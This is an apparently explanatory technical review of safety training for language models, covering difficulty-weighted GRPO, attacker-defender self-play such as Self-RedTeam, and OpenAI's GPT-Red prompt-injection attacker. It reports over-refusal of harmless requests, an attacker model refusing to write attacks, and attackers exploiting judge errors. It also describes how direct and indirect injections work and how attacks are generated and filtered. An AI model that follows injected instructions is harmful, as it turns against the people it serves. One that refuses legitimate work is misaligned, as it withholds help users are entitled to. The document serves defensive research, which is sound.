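By default, the target difficulty d* is the average difficulty of the remaining prompts, and the width s is the standard deviation of those difficulties. If the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, prompts of difficulty 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get weights of 1, 0.61 and 0.14. These defaults are fairly mild. If difficulties followed a bell curve, the weighting would narrow their spread by only about 29%, though Sun and colleagues describe the resulting sample as sharply peaked.

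GRPO already gives mixed groups more weight, and this selection adds to that effect. With the graded reward, four safe responses can also form a mixed group if they differ in usefulness, so they produce an update where a safe-or-unsafe reward would not. But dividing by σ removes the scale of the difference, so rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 lead to exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. A slightly more useful refusal can therefore carry as much weight as the only safe response in a group.

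Sun and colleagues support the selection itself with one comparison of training curves. The reward rose and settled with selected prompts but never converged with randomly sampled ones. This suggests that selection stabilises training, but the two curves measure reward on different prompts, and they give no safety scores for the random version. The comparison also can't separate the effect of dropping easy prompts from that of the Gaussian weights.

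The full method made models much safer. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The StrongReject column averages results on plain requests and two kinds of attack, and the last column averages results on three tests of harmless requests.

| | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, StrongReject | Harmless requests refused |
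|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.8% | 49.8% | 4.7% |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 1.6% | 0.4% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 4.4% | 3.5% | 22.3% |

The paper's headline safety scores, which are also its best, come from the version that refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts halved over-refusal but made the model slightly less safe. Plain GRPO with a single safety reward did slightly better than SAVeR² on WildJailbreak, with 0.8% harmful responses, but worse on StrongReject, with 6.8%. The methods differ in their rewards, their data and how they protect reasoning ability, so comparing them doesn't show what the difficulty weights contributed.

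### Where a difficulty factor has to go

A developer can also weight prompts inside GRPO by multiplying the advantages by a factor after they have been divided by the standard deviation. This works like an ordinary loss weight. Multiplying every reward in a group by 1.5 doesn't change the advantages, because it also multiplies the group's average and standard deviation by 1.5.

The title of Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, suggests the version that would cancel. But their method, DR-IRL, defines the advantage as

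$$A_i = \alpha(x)\,\frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

so the difficulty factor α(x) does survive. The rewards come from separate reward models for seven categories of harm, each of which learns from example refusals.

The factor α(x) has two parts. The first gives a prompt more weight the less the model's response resembles the example refusal. The second is the same for every prompt in a category and depends on how far apart the reward model scores the two responses. Cheng and colleagues call prompts with dissimilar responses "simpler" because the two responses are easier to tell apart. In safety training, though, a response unlike the refusal often means that the model complied, and Kumar and colleagues' margin would tend to class such a prompt as hard. So despite the label "simpler", DR-IRL probably gives more weight to prompts on which the model fails.

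However, the weights vary little. If the similarity lies between 0 and 1, the formula for the first part means a prompt can count at most 1.46 times as much as another in the same category. In large groups, GRPO's own weight on the contrast differs fivefold between a prompt the model succeeds on half the time and one it succeeds on 99% of the time.

The factor therefore seems to have a surprisingly large effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, DR-IRL scored 0.936 on StrongReject, where 1 is best, and removing both parts of the factor lowered the score by about 0.08. Cheng and colleagues describe the version without the factor as equivalent to ordinary GRPO, yet their GRPO baseline scored only 0.811, so something else must account for the rest of the difference between DR-IRL and GRPO. The baseline figures may also contain copying errors, because GRPO's results for Llama match those of direct preference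 optimization to two decimal places on five of the eight benchmarks. Repeated runs with the same reward models, with and without α(x), would show whether such small differences in weight can matter this much.

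## What changes when an attacking model supplies the prompts?

GRPO can only weight the prompts that a developer gives it. An attacking model writes new prompts during training and earns a reward when the defender, the model being trained for safety, fails on them, so it writes more of the prompts that currently work. Once the defender learns to handle those prompts, they stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find others. The attacker's prompts therefore follow the defender's weaknesses without the developer having to keep measuring difficulty.

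### How the attacker sets the weights

Suppose the attacker starts by drawing prompts from a distribution D, and its reward for a prompt x is the defender's failure rate on it, h(x). Developers usually also penalise the attacker for moving away from D. If the penalty is τ times the KL divergence, the attacker's best distribution is

$$\pi_A(x) = \frac{D(x)\,\exp(h(x)/\tau)}{\sum_{x'} D(x')\,\exp(h(x')/\tau)}$$

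These are the exponential weights from distributionally robust optimization (DRO). An attacking model has to find these weights by trial and error, but unlike DRO, it can add prompts that nobody has collected.

The table applies the formula to three kinds of prompt that are equally common at first, with τ = 0.1.

| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at first | 1% | 40% | 20% |
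| Attacker's share | 1.8% | 86.5% | 11.7% |
| Failure rate after training on B | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Attacker's new share | 10.9% | 16.3% | 72.8% |

Training both models together turns this into a two-player game. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write its objective as

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\; y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

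where π_A is the attacker, π_D is the defender and r(x, y) is a reward model's score for response y, between −1 and 1. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, a method that first appeared in 2025, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a plain prompt from WildJailbreak, called a seed, and rewrites it to look adversarial. The defender then responds. In either role, the model can reason privately before it writes. Half of the 26,000 seeds were harmful and half harmless, and the attacker rewrote half of each kind. The defender received the others unchanged.

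A judge model decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmfulness of its response and another for refusing correctly or incorrectly. If both amounts are 1, its reward is:

| Defender's response | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Harmless answer | 0 | +2 |
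| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

The attacker receives the defender's reward with the opposite sign, plus a reward for keeping harmful seed prompts harmful and harmless ones harmless. The harmless seeds keep the defender from winning by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, adding the same kind of ordinary fine-tuning data to both. Each cell gives results for the original model, the model trained on fixed prompts and the self-play model, in that order. The last column covers harmless prompts that look adversarial.

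| | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, HarmBench attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 / 65.5 / 53.9% | 26.5 / 19.3 / 17.8% | 0.8 / 1.5 / 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9% | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1% | 0.8 / 0.8 / 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2% | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4% | 0.8 / 1.2 / 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4% | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4% | 1.6 / 5.9 / 6.4% |
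| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal mechanism removed | 99.1 / 43.2 / 24.0% | 65.4 / 26.0 / 22.1% | 0.8 / 10.6 / 19.4% |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak's attacks for every model, but the HarmBench results were mixed and over-refusal rose slightly more. The smaller differences may be noise, since the last model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak varied by about 8 points between checkpoints.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the fixed set seems to have contained only plain prompts, because Liu and colleagues kept WildJailbreak's adversarial ones for testing. The earlier WildJailbreak experiments showed that training on plain prompts does little against adversarial ones. Even an attacker that never learned might therefore have produced much of the improvement.

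### Does the attacker need to learn?

*Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an attacker that writes eight versions of each prompt from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. A version scores higher the more it makes the defender favour the dataset's rejected response over the chosen one. DPO then trains the attacker to prefer its highest-scoring version to its lowest-scoring one, and trains the defender to prefer the chosen response when given the highest-scoring version. In the control, the attacker writes prompts in the same way but is not updated.

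| ASR on Mistral 7B | Plain requests | Rewriting by a model | Rewriting, with examples of successful attacks | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.25% | 46.25% | 43.75% | 67.50% |
| DPO, no attacker | 32.50% | 33.00% | 33.75% | 58.75% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.25% | 30.50% | 37.50% | 55.00% |
| Learning attacker | 11.25% | 16.00% | 23.75% | 41.25% |

The fixed attacker was hardly better than no attacker, so most of the gain came from letting the attacker learn. On Llama-3-8B, which already had safety training, the learning attacker clearly helped against only one of the four attacks.

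Over-refusal on Mistral apparently doubled, from 20.00% of XSTest's harmless prompts to 40.89%, but the second figure is doubtful. Wang and colleagues describe it as a rate over 250 harmless prompts, yet 40.89% of 250 isn't a whole number. The figure matches 184 out of 450, the size of the full test with its harmful prompts, and nearly all their other XSTest figures fit 450 too. If they used the full test, the increase includes correct refusals, and the true change in over-refusal could be much smaller.

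### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues support self-play with a theorem about Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. They assume that an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one at least 0 and a plain refusal exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. At an equilibrium, the defender then responds safely to every prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

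1. Suppose that the defender responds unsafely to some prompt x₀.
2. The attacker could send x₀ every time and bring the average reward down to −1. At an equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so the average must already be −1.
3. The defender could refuse everything, which would raise the average to 0.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so this wasn't an equilibrium.

The third step works because a refusal always scores better than an unsafe response. Giving refusals a score of zero lets helpful answers score higher, but it doesn't guarantee that the defender gives any. Suppose no response to some harmful prompt scores better than a refusal. If the attacker sends only that prompt and the defender refuses everything, neither can improve its score by changing strategy. The theorem therefore allows a model that refuses every request.

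The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their responses. With sampling, the same argument only shows that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero. If safe responses to a prompt score 1, the defender could respond unsafely half the time and still meet that condition, as long as the attacker doesn't send that prompt at the equilibrium.

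The actual training adds rewards for format and for faithfulness to the seed, which aren't part of the zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues interpret these rewards as limits on the strategies each player may use, and state that the theorem applies unchanged. However, one of these limits forbids refusing harmless prompts, which rules out the switch in step 3. The proof could probably use a defender that refuses only harmful prompts instead, but it would have to assume that one is available.

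In all these versions, "safe" means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model misses a kind of harm, the defender can still produce that harm at an equilibrium. An attacker may also learn to trigger the judge's mistakes instead of real failures by the defender. Liu and colleagues tested whether their results depended on one judge by training Qwen2.5 7B with a different judge from the one used in testing. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell to 44.1%, compared with 48.9% when the same judge did both, so the gains don't seem to come from exploiting that judge's quirks.

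The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and here it evidently didn't. The defender came to respond harmlessly to nearly 100% of its own attacker's prompts, but the 14-billion-parameter model still failed on 37.2% of WildJailbreak's attacks. At an equilibrium, the attacker would have switched to prompts like the ones that succeeded.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied self-play on a much larger scale. In December 2025, it was already testing its browser agent with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a successor that mainly writes prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model disobey the people it should be working for. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's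 instructions. In an indirect one, the instruction is in outside material such as an email, web page or file.

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text and a goal for the attack, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
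3. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, which earn nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

The defender has to finish its task, so it can't win by refusing everything. The task therefore serves the same purpose as Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds.

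The validity checks stop the attacker from winning in ways that no real attacker could. The attacker may change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, and some tasks also limit the attack's length or format. When the attacker tries to obtain harmful help, the system rejects conversations that no user would plausibly have and prompts that already contain the forbidden information.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. In an experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

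GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of earlier models. The run took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, which makes it the largest safety training run any developer has documented.

A smaller controlled experiment supports training the attacker. Wallace and colleagues trained each defender against one of three attackers: a frozen one, a frozen one that could test and revise its attacks, or one that learned through self-play. Defenders that faced the learning attacker became robust to unfamiliar direct injections fastest and ended up the most robust. This agrees with the Mistral result.

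### How well GPT-5.6 resists injections

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, so the attacker had apparently stopped learning by then. If so, it could still adapt its attacks to a particular defender by trying and revising them, but its overall strategy no longer changed in response to GPT-5.6. There is also slower feedback between attackers and defenders from one generation of models to the next, since OpenAI had trained several earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

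To build a hard test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by their average success rate against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on task collections missing from its training, including all tasks in which an agent writes software.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% depending on the test |
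| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | ASR below 4% |
| Attacks that people wrote for that competition | None succeeded |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | Failed on 0.05% |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's project announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). The first row looks much worse because it includes attacks selected for their success, so it is weak evidence of how often a typical attack works.

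Training on weaker attacks carried over to stronger ones, which is encouraging, but this isn't evidence that weaker attacks make better training data, because nobody trained a version of GPT-5.6 on the stronger half of the attacks for comparison. OpenAI also changed much else between models, so it's unclear from the results how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red.

In the repeated injection exercise, where GPT-Red could query each model while developing its attacks, the ASR of less than 4% is an average over attempts. At 4%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 34% of the time. Persistent attackers could therefore still succeed, though this test did not include the other safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

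In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, after further training with the same approach. At those rates, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds would fall from 32% to about 2%. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red training didn't harm GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default, but the announcement gives no over-refusal rates.

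### Requests for harmful help

Resistance to prompt injections may not carry over to harmful requests. To resist an injection, a model has to identify who is giving an instruction, whereas to refuse a harmful request it has to identify what its answer would help someone do. Wallace and colleagues included attempts to obtain harmful help in GPT-Red's training, but acknowledge that it had less practice with these than with injections.

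The versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in August 2026 show a similar gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that they resisted multi-turn jailbreaks only about as well as recent predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all the known injections through connected services, but GPT-5.5 Instant had already resisted them all, so this test could no longer measure progress. OpenAI ran these safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, unlike the GPT-Red tests, and warned that the jailbreak results were only a rough guide.

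Astra also improved against prompts written by attacking models. OpenAI tested it on a fixed set about biological risks, violence and cybersecurity, written to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models were bound to do badly on such prompts, so comparing them with Astra exaggerates its progress. Astra's refusal rates were still high even though half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which is more convincing evidence. Astra also did better than earlier models against separate attackers that adapted over several turns and differed considerably from those in training.

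### Where the attacker's distribution goes wrong

An attacker facing a fixed defender gains little by varying a successful attack. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 86.3% of such an attacker's prompts relied mainly on one tactic. With self-play, the most common tactic accounted for only 29.8% of prompts. The effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the tactics' shares, was 1.9 with a fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play.

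The penalty for moving away from the starting distribution does little to prevent this collapse. Self-RedTeam's penalty factor corresponds to τ = 0.01 in the formula for the attacker's weights. If one prompt reliably received a reward one point higher than another, its relative probability would eventually grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Training stops long before that, but variety still has to come mainly from the changing defender. Even with a changing defender, the self-play attacker's prompts were only about 4% more diverse than the untrained model's by an embedding-based measure, so self-play mostly preserved existing variety.

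A defender that is still being trained can lose its resistance to older attacks, because the attacker sends fewer prompts of a given kind once the defender handles them well. In the three-kind example, B's share drops from 86.5% to 16.3% after one round of improvement. If later training undoes some of that improvement, the attacker could in principle return to B, but only if it still produces B often enough to detect that B works again.

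Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker forgets by pairing attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender, so they hadn't just learned to beat the latest one. This is weaker evidence about whether the defender forgets. For Astra, OpenAI checks the defender directly by also repeating jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. A developer could go further by reserving a share of each training batch for old attacks, whether or not the current attacker still writes them.

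The attacker may also drift towards prompts that no person would send. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The original model's perplexity was 8.62 on its own attacks and 24.74 on those of a self-play attacker. They interpret the higher figure as a sign of new strategies, but it could equally mean that the prompts had become less natural. GPT-Red's plausibility filter for harmful requests addresses this problem more directly, although its effect depends on how well it identifies the kind of prompts real users write.

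Even realistic prompts can come from the wrong distribution. In the formula, a prompt's weight depends on how often the defender fails on it and on D(x), how readily the attacker writes it. If the attacker rarely uses a language, training may miss the defender's weaknesses in that language, even if many users speak it. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker shared the defender's training, so it sometimes refused to write attacks. With Llama 3.1 8B, it refused 25.3% of the requested attacks, compared with at most 0.11% for the Qwen models. If it mostly refuses on the most dangerous subjects, those subjects get less weight in the defender's training.

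Developers have some control over the prompts because they choose the attacker's starting material. Self-RedTeam's seeds largely determine the topics, and the attacker mainly changes the wording. GPT-Red works within tasks that OpenAI adapted from its ordinary training, so the attacks occur in settings that resemble the model's intended work. Neither method accounts for how often real users attempt attacks. A developer who cares about frequency could draw the seeds from recent conversations and limit how much the attacker can change each topic's share of the prompts.
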